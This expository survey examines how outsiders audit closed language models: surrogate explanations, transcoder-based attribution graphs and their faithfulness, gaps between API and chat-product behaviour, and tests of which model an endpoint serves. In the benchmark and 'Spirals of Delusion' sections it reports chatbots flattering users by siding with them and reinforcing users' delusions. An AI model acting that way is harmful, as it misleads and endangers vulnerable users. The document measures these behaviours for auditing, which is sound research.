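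The second check, whether the two models agree on a question, improves accuracy considerably. On high-school chemistry questions, formulas fitted to Qwen 2.5-7B correctly predicted GPT-4o's answers on 58.6% of altered copies. This rose to 73.4% on questions where the two models agreed. Formulas fitted to GPT-4o itself were right 80.4% of the time, so the proxy's formulas were about 91% as accurate with the check and 73% as accurate without it.

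### Why the two results are compatible

Liu and colleagues measure whether a formula predicts the target's *answers*, while Chlenski and colleagues compare the size and direction of each sentence's effect. A surrogate can do perfectly on the first measure and very badly on the second. Take a prompt with two sentences, A and B, to which both models answer "true" with log-odds of 6:

| | Target's log-odds | Proxy's log-odds |
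|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 6 | 6 |
| A deleted | 2 | 5 |
| B deleted | 5 | 2 |
| Both deleted | 1 | 1 |

The log-odds stay above zero in every row, so both models always answer "true". A formula fitted to the proxy predicts the target's answer on every copy, for 100% fidelity. But it gives B four times the weight of A, the reverse of their weights in the target.

The 90% is also measured against the target's own LIME formulas, which are imperfect, and it covers only inputs on which the models agree. Chlenski and colleagues included questions on which the models disagreed. Their results partly support the second check, because attribution fidelity rose to between 0.51 and 0.56 when both models were right, which is better than 0.45 but still far from complete agreement.

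Whether a proxy is good enough depends on its use. Liu and colleagues used proxy explanations to decide which worked examples to cut from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, random deletion removed 46% of the examples, proxy explanations 55% and GPT-4o's own explanations 60%. The proxies therefore achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's own explanations did. They did better at finding examples that the researchers had planted to mislead GPT-4o. On all three tasks, they recovered over 90% of the possible gain in accuracy over random deletion.

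A mistake in shortening a prompt does little harm, because the user can measure GPT-4o's performance on the shortened version. But a claim that GPT-4o refused a loan because of a particular sentence goes unchecked unless someone deletes that sentence and queries GPT-4o again.

### When the target returns no probabilities

The makers of the closed models in both studies have since released much stronger ones. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family because users can't get log-probabilities from them. An auditor cannot measure attribution fidelity this way for such models.

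An auditor who sees only a model's answers can estimate their probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting. This works when the two answers are about equally likely, since 400 repetitions then give each answer's probability to within about five percentage points. But GPT-4.1's log-odds on BoolQ sometimes exceeded 30, which means a chance of about one in ten trillion of giving the other answer. If deleting a sentence cut the log-odds from 30 to 15, the effect would be very large, but no practical number of repetitions would reveal it. The auditor can still test whether a deletion changes the answer, which is enough for some claims about causes but not for comparing the influence of two sentences.

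Even APIs that return log-probabilities give them only for the most likely tokens, so when a model is nearly certain of "true", "false" may be missing from the list. In a typical pair that included GPT-4.1, about a quarter of the deletions were excluded from the comparison for this reason, and they were the ones where the model was most confident.

A successful check can also go out of date. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in all five repeat runs, but those results correlated at only 0.925 with attributions collected about two months earlier. Chlenski and colleagues concluded that the model behind the API had changed in between.

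### Reasons to expect transfer

If direct checks are unavailable, the case for a surrogate has to rest on general reasons to think models are alike. The best known is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that models converge on a shared way of representing the world as they are trained. Part of the evidence is that a learned linear transformation can sometimes join two networks by converting one network's internal numbers into a form the other can use.

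Chlenski and colleagues consider a target whose last layer is a fixed linear transformation of the surrogate's, where the transformation also lines up the directions that separate "true" from "false". Every deletion then changes the target's log-odds by the same constant multiple of its effect on the surrogate's, and attribution fidelity is 1. The measured fidelity of about 0.4 for open models paired with closed ones rules out a close match of this kind on BoolQ.

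They found more agreement between open models on how far a deletion moved the last layer than on the direction it moved. For passage sentences, the r² between models was 0.599 for the size of the movement and 0.137 for its alignment with the true–false direction. They acknowledge that this doesn't refute the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues relied largely on a looser test of whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Models can pass that test and still use the same sentence differently.

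Better evidence for transfer comes from research on training data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether data that helps a small model also helps a larger one. They trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their errors on six tests. Across the datasets, the errors of models with 57 million parameters generally rose and fell with those of the 760-million-parameter reference models, even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. The small models took 175 times less computation to train. Models with 40 million parameters were less reliable, and their errors tracked those of the larger models poorly on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

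Khaddaj and colleagues also traced the behaviour of image classifiers to individual training pictures. Scores computed on a network 1,000 times smaller predicted the effect of changing the training set almost as well as scores from the large network, though both predicted it weakly, with correlations of 0.19 for the small network and 0.21 for the large one.

This evidence strongly supports using small models to choose training data, because the researchers made the same change to models of both sizes and compared the effects. It only indirectly supports using small models to explain a particular answer, which depends on how a finished model responds to a prompt. Their largest language model was also about 90 times smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llamas in the BoolQ comparison.

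### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Another option is to ask the target model about itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, discusses the "privileged access hypothesis", which holds that a model can use information about its own workings that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour. If this is right, a different model cannot reliably draw on that information when explaining the target.

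In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that contained a hint such as "Hint: A". They trained models to predict whether it would change its answer if the hint were removed, and what the new answer would be. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B after the same training. Without training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right only 8.9% of the time, so asking a model about itself is not enough.

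The trained Qwen may not have needed insight into its own reasoning, because it could work out its own answer to the question without the hint, while Llama had to predict Qwen's answer. Qwen's lead over Llama was smaller, 64.0% to 54.1%, when the models had to predict the effect of replacing some of Qwen's internal values.

In another experiment, more encouraging for the use of surrogates, Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features, the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. On a harder test with complete internal states, the two Llamas scored 49.7 and 49.3, and Qwen scored only 21.1. The close relative did about as well as the model itself, which suggests that the advantage comes from similar internals. However, outsiders rarely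 have an open relative of a closed model.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports privileged access with a different test. It replaced models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were better for predicting its behavior on related inputs, even when the other explainer was a stronger model.

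Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied self-prediction on more varied behaviour. They collected odd responses from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. The trained models did much better than untrained ones on new cases, including questions with planted hints, which were not in the training. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the models did this through privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a result that counts against privileged access, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than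 that of other models.

These experiments differ in what the models had to predict and in how much training they received, so they don't settle whether privileged access exists. Reading a model's internals from outside may not work any better. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading the target's internal activity, and none helped it predict the effects of edits better than it could from the conversation alone.

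### What distillation does to internal mechanisms

Someone who can query a closed model can train an open "student" model to imitate it, then study the student. Stanton and colleagues showed that students often fail to match the outputs of the models they imitate. Even a student that matched them well might compute its answers differently.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, examined this in GPT-2, an early language model with 12 layers, and its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2. They used two tasks for which earlier researchers had identified GPT-2's circuit, the small set of components that performs the task. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information from some words to others.

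One task is to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the park. Ben gave a ball to" with the correct name, Anna. GPT-2 ranked the correct name above the other 94.8% of the time. DistilGPT-2 did so only 35.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two names. It may favour the name that appears twice, though Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not test this. GPT-2 relies on heads in its last few layers that copy the correct name, and no head in DistilGPT-2 did this. Some of DistilGPT-2's heads had attention patterns quite similar to those of the copying heads, so similar attention was again poor evidence of similar function.

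The other task is to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The student kept most of this ability, with 87.3% accuracy against the teacher's 94.0%. A head in the student's layer 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as the head in the teacher's layer 9 that compares the years. Someone who studied only this task would conclude that distillation preserves mechanisms and moves them to earlier layers.

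Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied the same two models on number sequences. They found that the student had merged some of the teacher's functions into single components, dropped others, and relied more heavily on the few components that remained. They saw the same general pattern in two other teacher–student pairs, including Llama-3.1-8B and a student about half its size. They reported similar patterns on the task with names, where Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the circuit had collapsed completely, so the collapse may depend on the prompts or the method.

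Researchers can train a surrogate to match the original model's mechanisms more closely. In *Circuit Distillation* (2025), a student model learns to imitate the teacher's relevant circuits as well as its outputs. Compared with students trained on outputs alone, these students used mechanisms closer to the teacher's and performed better on their tasks. The training requires the teacher's internal values, which are available to a closed model's owner but not to an outside auditor.

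## Simplified copies of a network's internals

Even researchers with full access to a language model usually explain it through a simplified copy, because the model's own parts are hard to read. Each of its MLP layers, which transform the information held at each word, contains thousands of units called neurons, and one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models have to represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. The Anthropic team therefore built a copy out of more readable parts and traced the computation there.

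### Transcoders and replacement models

The readable part is a *transcoder*, a network trained to imitate an MLP layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were among the first to use transcoders for tracing computation. A transcoder takes the layer's input h and computes

z = f(W₁h + b₁)
predicted output = W₂z + b₂

Here z is a long list of numbers called features, and f sets the weak ones to zero. Training rewards accurate outputs and penalises active features, so only a few features are active on any word. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

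Ameisen and colleagues used *cross-layer* transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 were active per token. Its reconstruction error was still 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect copy.

A replacement model replaces the output of every MLP layer with the transcoder's output and leaves the attention layers unchanged. For a research model with 18 layers, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was hard because it used only prompts on which the original chose the correct token with less than 80% confidence. Errors also accumulate, since each layer of the copy works on the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

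### How error terms produce an exact match

A copy that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*, a corrected copy for a single prompt:

1. Run the original on the prompt and record its internal values.
2. Freeze the attention patterns (how much each word draws on each other word) and the scaling factors that keep the numbers in range.
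3. Give the transcoder the recorded inputs, and subtract its predicted output from the true output of each MLP layer at each token.
4. Add these differences back as constants, called *error terms*.

*CodeCircuit* (2026) writes the correction as a formula. If m is the true output of a layer and m̂ is the transcoder's prediction, the corrected output is

m̂ + (m − m̂) = m

The local replacement model would match the original exactly for any m̂, even a transcoder that had random weights or always output zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, attributes the match to error terms that absorb whatever the transcoders miss. The match is therefore not evidence that the copy uses the original's mechanism.

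Suppose a layer computes x² and its input on one prompt is 3, so it outputs 9. A transcoder that computes 2x outputs 6. Adding the error term of 3 gives a corrected copy that computes 2x + 3, which also outputs 9 for this input. But if the input rises to 4, the original outputs 16 and the copy outputs 11.

The local model can have the wrong slope at the chosen point, so near that point it can be less accurate than the Taylor approximation Ameisen and colleagues compare it to. A straight-line Taylor approximation of x² at 3 matches both the function's value and its slope, which is 6. The local model's error term is a constant and can't correct a slope, so the local model keeps the transcoder's slope of 2.

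### Attribution graphs

Freezing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so researchers can calculate it exactly within the copy. An *attribution graph* shows these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and each edge shows how much one node contributes directly to another. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because its value can't be traced to other nodes in the copy.

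In Haiku's graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", some features estimated the sum's rough size, while others, on a separate path, combined a final 6 and a final 9 into a sum ending in 5. Together they produced 95. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, reports that several other groups have since built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings.

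Other graphs left out the important step. Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, but the graph showed only that it answered B because a feature marked the text after "(B)". Haiku chose between the years through attention, which the method freezes without explaining. In another case, Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled letters and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the refusal.

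### How much do the error terms contribute?

Two scores between 0 and 1 measure how much of a graph consists of readable parts. The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's direct inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

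In a chain of five links from a token to the output, each node might get 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error term. The completeness score would then be 0.9, but the replacement score would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, because every link loses some influence.

On one prompt from the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Part of this advantage may come from shorter paths. On another prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 links with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Cutting the chain in the example from five links to two raises its replacement score from 0.59 to 0.81 without making any link more accurate. A copy can get a higher replacement score by skipping steps that the original network takes.

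### Close layers and similar behaviour

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) distinguish reconstruction from replacement. A copy has good *reconstruction* if its layers' outputs are close to the original's, and good *replacement* if the whole copy behaves like the original when it runs without error terms. They class the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name. They measure replacement by comparing the probabilities that the copy and the original give to each possible next token.

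In October 2026, researchers showed that a copy can reconstruct the original's layer outputs poorly but match its next-token probabilities well. They compared transcoders with *sparsified* layers, which keep the original neurons but use only the most active ones on each token, often about 50. They also trained a linear correction to each layer's output. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, the sparsified layers reconstructed the original outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but the copy built from them had next-token probabilities closer to the original's. The pattern held for other models.

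Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect behaviour. But some of the advantage may come from training the linear correction partly to match the original model's next-token probabilities, since transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. Without the correction, the sparsified layers of Gemma 3 4B did badly on both measures.

Their comparison of slopes gives more direct evidence about mechanism. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's slopes scored about 0.3 for agreement with the layer's slopes, where 1 is perfect agreement. The features that closely resembled a single neuron scored about 0.3 on their own, and all the other features together scored only about 0.05.

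They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Even with a million features each, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and about half of those resembled single neurons. An explanation that relies on an unmatched feature may depend on the random start as much as on the model. Such features can still help find concepts. Some transcoder features responded to particular two-word phrases, which single neurons almost never did.

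### When the inputs change

A copy can also match the original closely on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two-layer networks trained on sequences of brackets. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the networks had to predict which type should close next. The researchers then simplified the vectors that determine attention by keeping only four of their dimensions.

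The simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time when the pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Another simplification, which let each position attend to only one other, matched the original closely except on sequences nested more deeply than those in training. On those sequences, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. Someone studying the first copy would therefore have underestimated the original's accuracy on new patterns, while the second copy would have led them to overestimate its accuracy on deeper nesting.

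Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks that they trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. Their simplifications did not include transcoders, but Ameisen and colleagues accept that transcoders could fail in the same way, because even one with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the network's and fail on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that varied training data and the need to match every layer will reduce this risk.

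*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original model lacks. The original computed the absolute value of each number in a list separately. Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, but made one list 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this list and produced its answer in one step, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the original had memorised it. Penalising differences in slope between the transcoder and the original during training removed the feature. Olah calls the work very preliminary.

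### A copy that skips a step

A transcoder can match a network perfectly on every possible input and still have the wrong mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) describes a hand-built two-layer network that takes four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d, and answers yes if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and the second layer combines the results.

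A cross-layer transcoder trained on a two-layer network reproduced both layers' outputs on all 16 possible inputs without activating any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, recognising the four input combinations that give a yes and writing the final answer directly. But the original network needs its second layer to produce the answer. Per-layer transcoders, which have to imitate each layer separately, learned the two steps the network actually uses.

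Lange and colleagues blame the training objective. Activating another feature in a later layer incurs a sparsity penalty, while letting an already active feature write to another layer adds very little to the loss, so skipping the middle step adds less to the loss than including it.

Lange and colleagues found a similar disagreement in Gemma-2-2B, a real language model, when it completed a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". In the cross-layer graph, the model appeared to have simply memorised the text. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model predicted "selling" instead, and it made the same kind of change in a licence they had invented. This is good evidence that the verb features play a part, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't know the model's mechanism and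 can't be certain which graph is right.

### Checking a graph in the original network

The standard check is to change a feature and see whether the effect predicted by the graph appears in the original network. Researchers calculate how the change would alter the transcoder's outputs, insert the altered outputs into the original network, and run its later layers. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, explains that the test has to be run in the original because an intervention in the local copy agrees with the graph by definition. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that reading the result from the original's output keeps the check partly independent of the substitute.

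In the addition example, suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph's separate paths would suggest. The last digit matched that of 9 + 9, but this may be a coincidence, because suppressing the features for the final 9 in 59 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 ends in 2.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used the check on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an" because the next word will be "accountant". The graphs contained features for "accountant" before the model had produced the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely on prompts where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely on prompts where it had been wrong. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help, so the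 improvement did not come from disturbing the model's activations alone.

For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence that the graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in the local copy and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but many layers later the agreement was much worse. The graphs are therefore more reliable over a few layers than across the whole network.

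A successful check can also be weaker than it looks:

- **Direct effects are almost guaranteed to appear.** The researchers hold attention fixed, and the graph's edges come from the same linear calculation as the direct effects. The real test is whether later knock-on effects appear.
- **The researchers have a lot of freedom.** Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features together and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values to change the output.
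- **Attention stays fixed.** If a feature works by changing where the model attends, the check misses that effect.

The check can also miss a skipped step. In Lange and colleagues' hand-built network, the cross-layer graph leaves out the second layer's work but would still pass. The graph predicts that suppressing the lookup feature for a "yes" input would remove the answer. This would also happen in the original network, because the second layer would no longer receive the results it needs. Lange and colleagues recommend a better test, which is to break the link between layers by erasing only the first layer's results before they reach the second. The graph predicts that this would not change the answer, but the original network would lose it.

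### Using old transcoders on a new version

Companies keep updating their models, and training new transcoders takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep using transcoders trained on an earlier version of a model.

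In *Circuit-Diff* (September 2026), Friedman and Song (a different Friedman from the bracket study) tested the effect of very small updates. They edited the weights of Gemma-2-2B to change one fact at a time, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and kept a transcoder trained on the unedited model. Over 20 edits, the median replacement score on prompts about the changed fact fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. On prompts about other subjects, neither score changed much.

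Friedman and Song think the error terms absorbed what the old transcoder could no longer represent. The difference between the two scores is partly to be expected when paths have several links. In the five-link chain, lowering each node's readable share from 90% to 84% reduces completeness by 0.06 and the replacement score by 0.17. A researcher who looked only at completeness could easily miss the damage. Checking whether the local copy still matched the edited model would not reveal it either, because new error terms would restore the exact match.

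Further training of the transcoder on the edited model didn't restore the replacement score, but it lasted only 100 steps and used general wiki text, so it is weak evidence of what full retraining could achieve. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more than one fact, so it could make an old transcoder less accurate on many more subjects. Even where the scores don't drop, a feature's label is based on what activated it in the earlier model and may not describe its role in the new one.

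*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains new readable parts on the difference between a base model and a later version trained to reason. Its graphs show what changed but don't explain the base model's own computation. The responses they trace also come from the surrogate, which is the base model with the new parts attached, rather than from the reasoning model.

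## Audits through a developer interface and the product people use

An API may be an imperfect surrogate for a chat product that carries the same model name. The product puts other layers around the model, and outsiders can't confirm that it runs the same version. Yet researchers run most of their chatbot tests through APIs and often report the results as facts about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### The same questions by both routes

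For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann, Ho and Koyejo tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They sent each question to the chat window and to the closest matching API within seconds, so that a model update was unlikely to come between the two. They put every question into a fresh chat with memory and personalisation switched off, and ran each one five times. They turned off web search and other tools, except in Gemini, which they could only instruct not to search.

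The API's lead in accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points across the nine benchmarks. The API was also more consistent. Two runs of the same question agreed on whether the answer was right 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the chat window. The averages conceal a wide spread:

| System | Benchmark | API | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | AITA (flattery) | 72.6% | 44.2% |
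| GPT 5.4 Thinking | WinoGrande (common sense) | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | BBQ (social bias) | 91.5% | 93.9% |

The largest gap was on AITA. Each item pairs a post about a personal conflict with a rewritten version that reverses who is in the wrong, and a model loses points if it sides with the poster both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this on 27% of the pairs through the API and on 56% in the chat product, so an auditor who used only the API would have reported about half as much flattery as users were getting. AITA also contributes a lot to the overall average, and on the other eight benchmarks the API's lead was about 2.4 points.

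A gap of a few points between the API and the chat window can change which model looks better. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 88.9% through the API but about 84.3% in the chat window, which is below the 85.7% that the older GPT 5.3 Instant scored through the API. The API and chat rankings of the seven systems had an average correlation of only 0.52. They agreed almost perfectly (0.96) on a knowledge test where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but hardly at all (0.11) on MMLU, a set of exam questions where every system scored between about 92% and 96%. An API ranking is therefore fairly safe to rely on only when the systems' scores are far apart.

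### Can an auditor imitate the chat product?

An API user can supply a system prompt, so Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the companies' own prompts. This lowered the consistency of the API's answers to close to the chat product's level, but it narrowed the average gap in accuracy by only 0.1 points. The circulated versions may have been incomplete or out of date.

Changing the temperature and the other setting that controls randomness made no significant difference to accuracy either, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight tests. But the researchers varied these settings on only two benchmarks, where GPT 5.4's gaps were about 2 points or less, so the settings could still explain some of its 19-point gap on WinoGrande.

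The study's main limitation is its approximate matching of models. No company reveals exactly which version answers in its chat window, so the researchers paired each product with the API model that had the closest documented name. Some of the gap may come from different weights, so we can't safely attribute it to hidden prompts or filters. The API score still doesn't describe the product any better, because users receive the chat product's answers whatever causes the gap.

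### Long conversations and silent updates

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared the API with ChatGPT using long conversations rather than benchmark questions, which are short and mostly have a right answer. They wrote 14 opening messages and had another language model, Kimi K2, play a user who was drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories. They ran each conversation for 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and in ChatGPT, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants copied the ChatGPT messages across by hand. Two people graded every reply for eight behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or suggesting outside help.

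GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. It also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT than through the API, though the difference was smaller. An auditor therefore can't correct API results by a fixed amount to estimate behaviour in ChatGPT.

A study that used only the API would also have greatly overstated how much GPT-5 reduced harmful behaviour for ChatGPT's users. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, whereas the API results imply a ratio of roughly six or more.

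With 14 conversations in each condition, the exact ratios are uncertain. The two graders' overall scores had a correlation of only 0.52, although the main results held with either grader. Because Kimi K2 responded to each reply it got, the two routes soon stopped receiving identical messages, and a small early difference could grow over 20 turns, as happens with real users. The API requests also passed through OpenRouter, a company that forwards queries to many models' providers, so the researchers weren't querying OpenAI directly.

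The result is still a problem for API audits, because OpenAI's documentation describes these two endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests) as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues compared tests of one endpoint two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Both endpoint names contain "latest", which lets OpenAI put a new version behind the same name, so results from such an endpoint need a date.

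### Health advice: what carries over and what doesn't

*Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of which claims hold for both the developer interface and the product. The study took 50 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service and put each one to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 three times by each route. The repeats matter because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. When GPT-5.4 searched the web, two answers obtained by the same route shared only 17% to 18% of their cited pages, compared with 10.9% for answers obtained by different routes. A researcher who ran each question only once per route would have attributed this disagreement to the route, although most of it also occurs between runs by the same route.

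The medical content differed only slightly between the two routes. The researchers listed the diagnoses, tests and referrals that each GPT-5.3 answer added to the patient's question. Two answers shared about 65% of these when they came by the same route and about 62% when they came by different routes. The levels of care that the answers named, from self-care to the emergency department, differed by a similarly small amount.

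Style and manner differed much more, and the differences were not consistent between model versions. GPT-5.3's answers averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the API. It asked the patient for more information in 76% of its ChatGPT answers and 54% of its API answers. This pattern reversed with GPT-5.4, which asked for more information in 52% of its ChatGPT answers and 77% of its API answers.

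An API test could support a claim about which conditions GPT-5.3 tends to mention, but not about how often ChatGPT asks patients for details. It is weaker evidence of safety, because two answers can mention the same emergency but differ on whether the patient should worry about it. Pu and colleagues tested ChatGPT without memory or connected medical records. They expect these features to widen the gap between ChatGPT and the API, and API users have no standard way to reproduce either.

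The product's behavior can also vary with the question. The researchers manually selected ChatGPT's health mode for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight all concerned someone else's health. An auditor who knew only the API would have no reason to check whether the product treats questions about the user's own health differently from questions about another person's.

### The dispute over voting questions

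People publicly argued about the difference between the routes just before the American midterm elections of November 2026. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Claude gave such answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

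Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of their research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since the developer interface and the product do differ. But it doesn't establish that the missing safeguards would have prevented many of the errors. The nonprofit's reply is the right kind of evidence, because only a direct comparison on the same questions can show whether they would have. However, the comparison was internal, and "comparable" could include a difference of several points.

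The benchmark study doesn't resolve this either. Wang and colleagues found that the three Claude models did better through the API, by an average of 2.4 to 3.7 points. If voting questions followed that pattern, the web version would have made slightly more errors than the API. But they had switched web search off, and search could matter a lot for registration deadlines, which change from one election to the next. An API request has no search tool unless the developer adds one. A useful comparison would therefore report the error rate for each route on the same days, with search on and off.

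After journalists tested AI models through their APIs and found poor answers about elections, Meta and Google told Proof News that the chat versions of their models would best reflect their work on accuracy for voters (*Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*). Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API's controls later. If that is right, the API results misrepresented the chatbot but accurately represented apps that other companies had built on the API without adding their own safeguards.

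NPR also ran its own test, in which four of five chatbots eventually listed candidates to consider. Anthropic answered that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to handle requests for voting advice better. This change, like those that harmed Claude Code, would not show up in an ordinary API test.

### Checking which model an endpoint serves

An API audit also assumes that the endpoint runs the model it advertises. Many companies host open models such as Meta's Llama, and a host can save money by storing the weights at lower precision or by substituting a smaller model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a check in which the auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source.

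The test depends on how often answers match. Its measure of difference is

(match rate within the trusted answers) + (match rate within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (match rate between the two sets)

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The trusted copy returns "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the endpoint returns each half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the endpoint match with probability 0.5, and so do one answer from the copy and one from the endpoint. The measure is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if the copy and the endpoint had the same probabilities.

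Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. Chance alone will usually make the measured difference between two sets of answers something other than zero, so the auditor can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and see how often the shuffled sets differ by as much as the original ones.

With about 25 prompts and ten answers to each, a test by Gao and colleagues typically detected a changed model 77% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The changes included lower precision and hidden watermarks. In summer 2024, they ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than a dollar each, and 11 endpoints failed. Some of the 11 differed more from Meta's published weights than a completely different model would have.

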